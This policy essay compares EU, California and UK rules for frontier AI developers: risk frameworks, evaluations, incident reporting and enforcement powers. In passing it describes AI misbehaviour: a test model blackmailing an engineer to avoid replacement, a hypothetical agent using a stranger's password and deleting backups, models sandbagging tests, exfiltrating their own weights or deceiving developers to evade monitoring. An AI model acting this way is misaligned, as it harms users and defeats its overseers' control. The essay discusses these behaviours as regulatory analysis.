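# EU rules for frontier AI compared with California's transparency law and the UK's voluntary testing

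## What the three regimes are and what they try to control

The European Union, California and the United Kingdom each oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government, tests models that companies choose to share with it.

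All three regimes deal with largely the same few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That makes the regimes comparable, but when a company that deals with all three improves its practices, outsiders have trouble telling which regime prompted the change.

### Frontier models and the companies behind them

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models trained on very broad data so that they can handle many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, gave three reasons why they are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and the capabilities tend to spread.

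The EU and California both identify the most capable models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It also lets the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises such models, designate smaller ones. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal threshold to apply. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it picks systems that are likely to match or surpass the current best.

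These categories overlap without being synonyms, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The gap between them is wide in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, cites a May 2026 list by the research group Epoch AI with three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds. (The list rests on outside estimates, since developers seldom disclose their compute, so the true number above California's line is probably higher.)

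Training at this scale costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few firms can afford. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice on severe risks, on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Governments focus on these firms because new dangers should appear in their models first, and because rules for a dozen rich companies avoid burdening the rest of the industry. The California legislature wrote both aims into SB 53.

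Training compute is a weak proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also improve when they get more computing time to work on a question, which a training threshold does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have a law apply to companies based on their spending on AI research, and SB 53's revenue test partly follows this approach. The EU's drafters worried that a compute threshold would cover too many models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them presumably nowhere near the frontier.

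### The risks at issue

All three regimes address biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risks", meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the UK's AISI also studies effects on individuals and society.

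One fear about weapons is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis given to legislators before the vote, describes an MIT classroom exercise in which students using chatbots got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, and advice on how to obtain them, within an hour. The exercise did not measure how much further the students got than they would have with a search engine. That difference matters because SB 53 excludes information that is already publicly available in similar form. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Inside Privacy summarises it, still finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk, because advice does not remove the practical obstacles to making such a weapon.

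The committee's chemical example comes from 2022, when researchers altered a drug-design system to select for toxicity instead of against it. In six hours it generated 40,000 candidate warfare agents. The system was specialised and far smaller than a frontier model, so neither compute threshold would cover it.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminal groups and state-backed attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to ASIS International's summary of the same international report. In April 2026, according to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

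Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. When California's legislators debated SB 53 in 2025, the evidence came from experiments. In one, Anthropic's researchers deliberately built a situation in which Claude Opus 4 learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him. In 2026, incidents involving AI agents made loss of control a concern outside the laboratory as well.

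### Conduct and behaviour

A government worried about these risks can try to constrain developer conduct, model behaviour, or both. Developer conduct is what the company does, including its procedures, disclosures, security and release decisions. Model behaviour is what the model does when people use or test it.

A company could follow every procedure and still release a model that causes damage. For example, it might publish a safety framework that sets the levels of biology or hacking capability at which it would add safeguards. Its staff test a new model, an outside evaluator repeats some of the tests, and the model scores below those levels. A risk committee approves the release, and the company files its reports on time. A month after release, a customer uses the model as an agent to move records between two databases. The model lacks access to one of them, so it logs in with a stranger's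 password it finds in an old file and deletes the backups that are blocking the transfer.

The company was honest and followed every step, but the customer created a situation the tests didn't cover. This is why AISI calls an evaluation a "snapshot" and thinks the science is too new to certify any system as safe. Conversely, a careless company may release a harmless model by luck.

SB 53 would probably not penalise the imaginary company. Its penalties are for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, and a harmful act by a model is not in itself any of these. The EU's rules go further by requiring the developer to mitigate serious risks, and the EU's code lists a model's "propensities", such as a tendency to disregard the law, among the things to assess. But an EU official would still have to judge whether the company's precautions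 had been good enough. A law can oblige only people and companies, so it can influence a model's behaviour only through what the developer does. The developer may not change its conduct in response to the rule, or may change it without affecting how the model behaves.

Ball and Ramakrishnan still think conduct is the better target. They argue that the dangerous properties of models are as yet too unclear and contested to write into a statute, and that some risks, such as a leak of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider, have little to do with a model's properties. That is a good reason to start with conduct, but whether well-run companies then produce well-behaved models is an empirical question that their argument does not settle.

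### Four regulatory tools

The regimes use several tools. A process duty requires a developer to take certain steps, such as assessing a model's risks before release or securing it against theft. A disclosure duty requires the developer to give the public or an authority information about those steps and their results. A developer files an incident report to tell an authority that something has gone wrong, usually within a deadline.

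Model evaluation means testing the model itself. AISI, for instance, runs automated sets of questions, gives models multi-step tasks such as finding hidden data in a target computer system, has experts probe for weaknesses, and compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Evaluation is the only one of the four that examines behaviour before harm occurs, though incident reports cover some of it afterwards.

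The table shows who must use which tool and where the information goes. In California, it often goes to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency.

| Tool | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process duty | Compulsory; records go to the AI Office | Compulsory for large developers, who write their own framework; the public can read it | None |
| Disclosure duty | Compulsory, through the code or an equivalent; full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries in some cases | Compulsory; mostly to the public, with summaries of risks from internal use going to Cal OES | None |
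| Incident report | Compulsory; to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Compulsory; to Cal OES, in confidence | None |
| Model evaluation | Compulsory; the developer runs or commissions the tests and reports to the AI Office | No prescribed tests; large developers publish summaries of the assessments they make under their framework | Voluntary; AISI runs the tests, gives the developer feedback and publishes some results |

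### Where the regimes came from

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up what was then the AI Safety Institute. (It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, and CSIS traces the compute threshold in most American state bills to it. EU negotiators were meanwhile rewriting their draft AI Act to take in models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Act became law in 2024. The Commission published the accompanying Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and the duties on frontier developers applied from 2 August. The AI Office had to wait another year for its powers to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines, which Christoph (2026) sets out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

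California first considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors, and to answer to a new state board. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to a rule about models themselves than anything in SB 53.

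Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened a group of academics, whose draft report, according to CalMatters, recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

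Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took up part of this advice. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, despite what the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called strong industry opposition. Like the vetoed bill, the new law applies only to the largest models, so it does little to meet the objection Newsom had put first, but it imposes lighter duties.

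Some of the same people were also involved in both the European and Californian rules. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned. CSIS concludes that the frameworks evolved together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each government had reached its position independently.

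### "Transparency-only" and "voluntary"

It is tempting to file California's law under "transparency-only", and the EU's code together with Britain's testing under "voluntary". Both labels mislead.

SB 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its safety framework as well as publish it (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer decides what the framework says, and may weaken it later if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. That worries the advocacy group ARI, which reports that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. The group adds that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, which is true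 of SB 53 but too strong a claim about the EU's rules.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act imposes binding duties to evaluate models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security. Developers can show compliance through the EU's code of practice. Those that do not sign it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta refused to sign, and Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed, but they must set their criteria before deciding whether to release a model.

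For the British arrangement the word "voluntary" is accurate. A developer that keeps its model from AISI breaks no law.

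## The case for the EU's combination of company duties and required evaluation

The EU's rules combine duties on the company with compulsory evaluation of its models. The case for doing both is that duties and tests make up for each other's weaknesses. A company can follow a careful procedure without learning much about its model, so testing is needed to find problems, and duties are needed to make the company respond to what testers find. Whether the EU has combined the two well depends on details that are mostly in the Code of Practice, because the Act itself is brief.

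### Which models the rules cover

The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure directly, so *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, adds a presumption that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold or add benchmarks without new legislation. The code's drafters urged the Commission to use such tools.

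Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The developer may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the systemic-risk category if the Commission finds the argument too weak. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out that the model meets the test.

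The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that free, downloadable models are not exempt from these duties. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

The four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act are broad:

- **Evaluation.** The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards.
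- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on to an "adequate" level.

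Article 55 does not list tests, define an acceptable level of risk or set deadlines in days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of this detail. It turns the article's four duties into ten commitments, with appendices on testing and security.

Following the code does not prove that a developer has complied with the Act. The Act grants a formal presumption of conformity only to developers that meet a future European technical standard, and the code's opening page states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a company had followed the code but still violated the Act.

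In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM, the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere. That number somewhat overstates support for the safety chapter, which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. xAI, a partial signatory, has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of capable downloadable models.

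A company that doesn't sign the code has the same four duties but must work out its own way of meeting them. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust under its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

### One model's path through the code

Consider again the imaginary company whose model, while working as a customer's agent, logged in with a stranger's password and deleted the backups in its way. Suppose the company has signed the code and is preparing to release that model in Europe.

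The company first needs a safety framework, which it must approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework defines "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability at which a risk becomes more serious. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. For each tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need, and it estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also explain how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days. At least once a year, the company reviews the framework and checks whether it has followed it.

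The framework also specifies who is responsible for managing risk. The code recommends that a board committee oversee risk management, that the executives who run research and products be responsible for the risks, and that a separate executive monitor them. This last executive must not be responsible for releasing products. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role checks whether the risk management system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these provisions, identifies this division of roles as the part most in need of clarification and gives companies a checklist.

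Next the company identifies the risks. For every model, it must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each risk could come about. The model tendencies it must consider include disregard for the law, such as using a stranger's password without permission.

The code then requires the company to test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a plausible misuser would, and they must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose because it has noticed the test. They must also match the conditions of use, so if the company knows that customers will run the model as an agent on their databases, its testers must give the model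 similar tools and access. That would have improved the odds of catching the password problem, although a tester would still have had to think of leaving an old password file within reach.

Testers also need access and time. Where appropriate, they work with the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards, and can read its reasoning. The code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Independent external evaluators must also test the model under the same standards, unless one of two exceptions applies. The company needs these outside testers' permission to store or analyse what they typed or what the model answered.

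The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or something as rough as "moderate". The company compares it with the criteria in its framework and adds a safety margin, in case the tests understated the model's abilities or users find a way round its safeguards. It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

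Those safeguards might include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what people ask it, or giving access only to vetted customers at first. They must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. The company's security plans must cover insiders as well as thieves as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The code counts the model itself as a possible insider, since it might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of storage. A model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security rules.

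Companies should give the AI Office a Model Report by the day they release a model. The report contains the company's detailed case that the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail, and all relevant test results. It also includes any available reports from external evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let officials examine some of the model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the company's scores. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with the main reasons. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

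After release, the company has to keep monitoring the model. It gathers information from users, researchers and incident databases, and gives enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The company has to update the Model Report when something seriously undermines its case for release. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report every six months even if nothing has changed.

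If the model contributes to serious harm, the deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm:

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

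The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The imaginary company would probably have five days to report if the login with a stranger's password counts as a serious breach, and 15 if only the lost backups count. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the customer had stopped the agent in time, the incident would have been a "near miss", which the company must consider in its risk assessments but need not report separately.

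### What the AI Office can do

The company decides whether its own model is safe enough, and the AI Office can then challenge the decision. The Act does not require approval before release, and a developer that has sent in its Model Report does not have to wait for an answer.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where dialogue falls short. Those powers have been in force since August 2026 and escalate in severity.

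*Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission demand the documents a developer has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after the power took effect.

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the board of national representatives, and it may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including access beyond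 what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are doing.

Under *Article 93*, again in the European Commission's text, the Commission can then require a developer to mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers suitable commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

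Article 93 lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on all developers of general-purpose models, but oddly does not mention Article 55. To order new safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission apparently has to carry out its own evaluation first and find "serious and substantiated concern". Restricting or recalling a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the Commission therefore needs less evidence for these more drastic steps than for ordering safeguards, though it would surely want an evaluation before removing a major model from the European market.

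The Commission can stop a release beforehand only by ordering interim measures under the same implementing regulation. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and it must first make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to show that its model was safe enough before anyone could use it. The EU has no such requirement, so the Commission has to notice a problem itself, and quickly enough to act before release.

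### Why duties and tests need each other

The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards, in a joint statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET similarly thought the chapter might shape what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers. Neither opinion is evidence that the rules work, and the drafters were judging their own text.

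The code's first recital describes risk assessment as "a multi-step process" and evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". On this view, a test is one step in a series of decisions, and the steps before and after it determine whether it is useful.

A company that only has to write a plan and follow it can comply while learning almost nothing about its model's dangers. For example, its plan might restrict access to any model that could give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. The company could then give the finished product a short quiz, see it refuse half the questions, and conclude that the model is below the threshold, even though the refusals hid what it was capable of. The EU's testing rules address this problem by requiring testers to try as hard as a real misuser would, where appropriate on a version of the model that does not refuse, and to send the AI Office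 the results with samples attached.

If an institute tests the same model well and finds that it does give such help, a developer with no duty to respond can still release the model on schedule. Under the EU's rules, the company must take the finding into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain to the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced that decision. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until new safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A company that released it anyway could face a fine or a recall.

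The company duties and required evaluation also complement each other after release. This may be the best part of the design, since no set of tests will anticipate everything that customers do. When the model deletes the backups, the company has to investigate the cause and report it. If the incident undermines the original case for release, the company must assess the risks again, this time testing for stray passwords as well. A reporting duty alone would not produce this better test, which relies on information that was unavailable before release.

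Confidentiality is another advantage. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, so a company can tell it things that would be unwise to publish, such as how attackers got round a safeguard. A regime that relies mainly on public documents lacks some of that detail.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defends the Act on broader grounds. In a speech reported by Politico and relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she called the law a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and argued that the right kind of regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. She was answering American complaints that regulation holds innovation back. Her point about trust could be true of any competent regulator, so it does little to support the EU's particular combination of duties and tests.

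### Developers write the thresholds and run most of the tests

These arguments all assume that the duties and the tests check each other, which they do less well when the same company controls both. The developer sets the limit for acceptable risk, chooses most of the tests, and decides whether the results are within that limit.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. What counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing are judgements, and in her view developers don't answer for them or have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to make particular ones.

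The code requires more here than her criticism suggests. A signatory has to justify its risk criteria in its framework and its decision to proceed in the Model Report. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. A company that set an absurdly high threshold would have to defend it in writing to an authority that can demand more information and test the model itself.

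But she is right that the results are hard to compare. One developer might restrict a model once it helps biology students with a dangerous procedure, and another only once it helps people with no training. Both could plausibly justify their choice. The AI Office would receive two documents that use the same terms for different levels of danger, and the public might see only summaries. The code requires criteria to be "appropriate", which its glossary links to best practice, among other things, and it defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. The code sets a higher standard, the "state of the art", in several areas, including evaluation. Even so, if all the leading companies relaxed their thresholds together, an official would find little basis in the text for objecting to any one of them.

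Self-testing raises a similar problem. The Decoder reported that the code's first draft called for independent experts to test these models before deployment and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final version keeps the independent evaluators, with exceptions, but gives the AI Office no routine role in testing before release.

There are decent reasons to let a developer run most of the tests. Its staff know the model, they can start months before release, and each outsider with deep access is another security risk. The rules also make cheating harder. A company that runs weak tests has to describe them to the AI Office, which can ask for a larger random sample of the model's answers and can repeat the tests under Article 92. But these checks mostly come after release, and a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal for a model that helps people find security holes.

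### The exceptions

A developer can skip the external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model may qualify on biological weapons but not on hacking. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The developer of a qualifying model also need not give outside evaluators access after release. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer need not update its report every six months.

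The exception is narrower than it sounds. A new flagship model that outperforms its predecessor at biology or hacking cannot use it for those risks. It should mainly benefit smaller and cheaper versions of models that have already gone through the process. Outside testing of every such version would take up scarce evaluators' time for little gain.

Two features are harder to defend. First, any model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a safe reference, even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and a cheaper version might have the same abilities as its reference but worse tendencies, such as being more likely to use other people's passwords. The code tells developers to consider differences in tendencies,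 but only those they know about, and an external evaluator might have discovered others.

The other exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then explain in the Model Report why it appointed no one, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could happen fairly often, since Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin. Without the exception, a handful of busy evaluators could delay a release. But as written, it lets a developer release a model without any outside test, relying on a safety margin the developer calculated itself.

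Christoph also worries that the system could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement without yielding "actionable safety information", and a Model Report could turn into that. The most promising defence is the requirement that companies state in advance what would invalidate their case for release. If the imaginary company had written that its model was safe because it would not use credentials nobody had given it, the deleted backups would have proved the company wrong, and the AI Office would have had a specific statement to hold it to. A commitment only to keep monitoring the situation would have given officials much less to work with.

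## The case for California's law on published frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 works the way a good Model Report does, by having a company commit to something specific in advance so that others can hold it to that. The commitment is public, and the company decides nearly everything in it. The law doesn't require any particular test, limit the level of risk or give the state access to the models. Supporters think this is about the right amount of law while the science of testing is young. It makes companies produce evidence about their models without requiring legislators to guess which tests will matter in two years.

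### Which developers and which risks

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes affiliates' revenue. A small lab inside a giant corporation therefore counts as a large developer, but an independent lab that has raised billions from investors does not if it has no products to sell yet.

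Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
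- by evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices does not count as damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It probably also excludes a model that defrauds a million people of $2,000 each. The losses would total $2 billion, but a court could well treat each fraud as a separate incident.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it cannot change them itself.

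### What developers must do

Every frontier developer has some duties under SB 53, and the large ones have more:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework |
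| Risks from internal use | None | Send Cal OES a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | No such statements about whether the company follows its framework |
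| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; tell covered staff their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the main risk the law creates for a smaller developer that ignores its duties is a lawsuit from a whistleblower.

A framework has to cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and who inside the company makes sure all this happens. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. Read literally, that wording would let a company write that it uses outside evaluators rarely and at its own discretion.

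The summaries on internal use cover a risk that a release report would miss. A company may use its best model for its own research well before customers get it, and the model might evade the company's oversight during that time. Cal OES receives these summaries in confidence but does not receive the full assessments, and the developer can propose sending the summaries less often than every three months.

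The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

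Only the deception category can cover a warning sign before anyone gets hurt. The hypothetical company whose agent used a stranger's password and deleted the backups would almost certainly have nothing to report in California, although it would have to report to the EU within days. State officials also decided that a real 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

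Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES too. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the state may pass them to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They generally have to say what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the original for five years. The ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

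The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. If the company fires an employee who then shows that the disclosure contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired them anyway.

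Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer who works on something else and happens to find a hidden test result might not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations. The engineer would still lack the extra protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and a danger can easily be legal under SB 53.

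### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

Company A promises in its framework that before each release, outside biologists will spend two weeks trying to get the model to help a novice make a pathogen. If they succeed, A will hold the model back. The next model is late, so A skips the test and releases it.

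Developer A now has to publish a transparency report. Reporting that the biologists tested the model would be a false statement, while admitting that they didn't would document a breach of its own framework. Leaving the subject out would make the report incomplete, since the law requires a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. The Attorney General could sue in any of these cases.

California has no inspectors to find breaches of a developer's published framework, so it relies on other people to notice them. If a framework promises that outside biologists will test a model and the developer skips that test, anyone can compare the framework with the transparency report and see that the test is missing. The biologists would know that nobody contacted them. Employees who run the developer's safety tests would also know, and they could tell the Attorney General. If the developer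 redacts the embarrassing passage, it has to give a reason, and a court can still demand the original.

A could have changed its framework first. The law allows 30 days to publish a change, so A could apparently drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public almost a month later. It would then probably avoid the charge of breaking its framework. But if A announced on Tuesday that it had followed its framework, while the public could still read only the old one, the statement might well mislead people. A would also have to explain publicly why it no longer considered the test necessary.

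Company B never promised such a test. Its framework says only that B assesses biological risks "using appropriate methods". B's staff give the model a short quiz, find the answers reassuring and release the model. B complies with the law by summarising the quiz and its results in its transparency report and stating that no outsiders were involved.

It is uncomfortable that only A is in legal trouble, since A may be the more careful company and have the safer model. But SB 53 exposes B to scrutiny, because a journalist, a business customer or a legislator can compare the two companies' frameworks and ask B why it considers a quiz enough. If B tries to look better by advertising "rigorous expert testing", it risks making a misleading statement of its own.

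### Why supporters prefer disclosure to fixed standards

The group that Newsom convened after his 2024 veto made the fullest case for starting with transparency. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) begin with how immature the field is. Medicine can base its rules on randomised trials, but AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. They also argue from the history of the internet that early policy choices are hard to undo. A legislature that made the wrong test compulsory could be stuck with it for years, and companies would put their effort into passing it.

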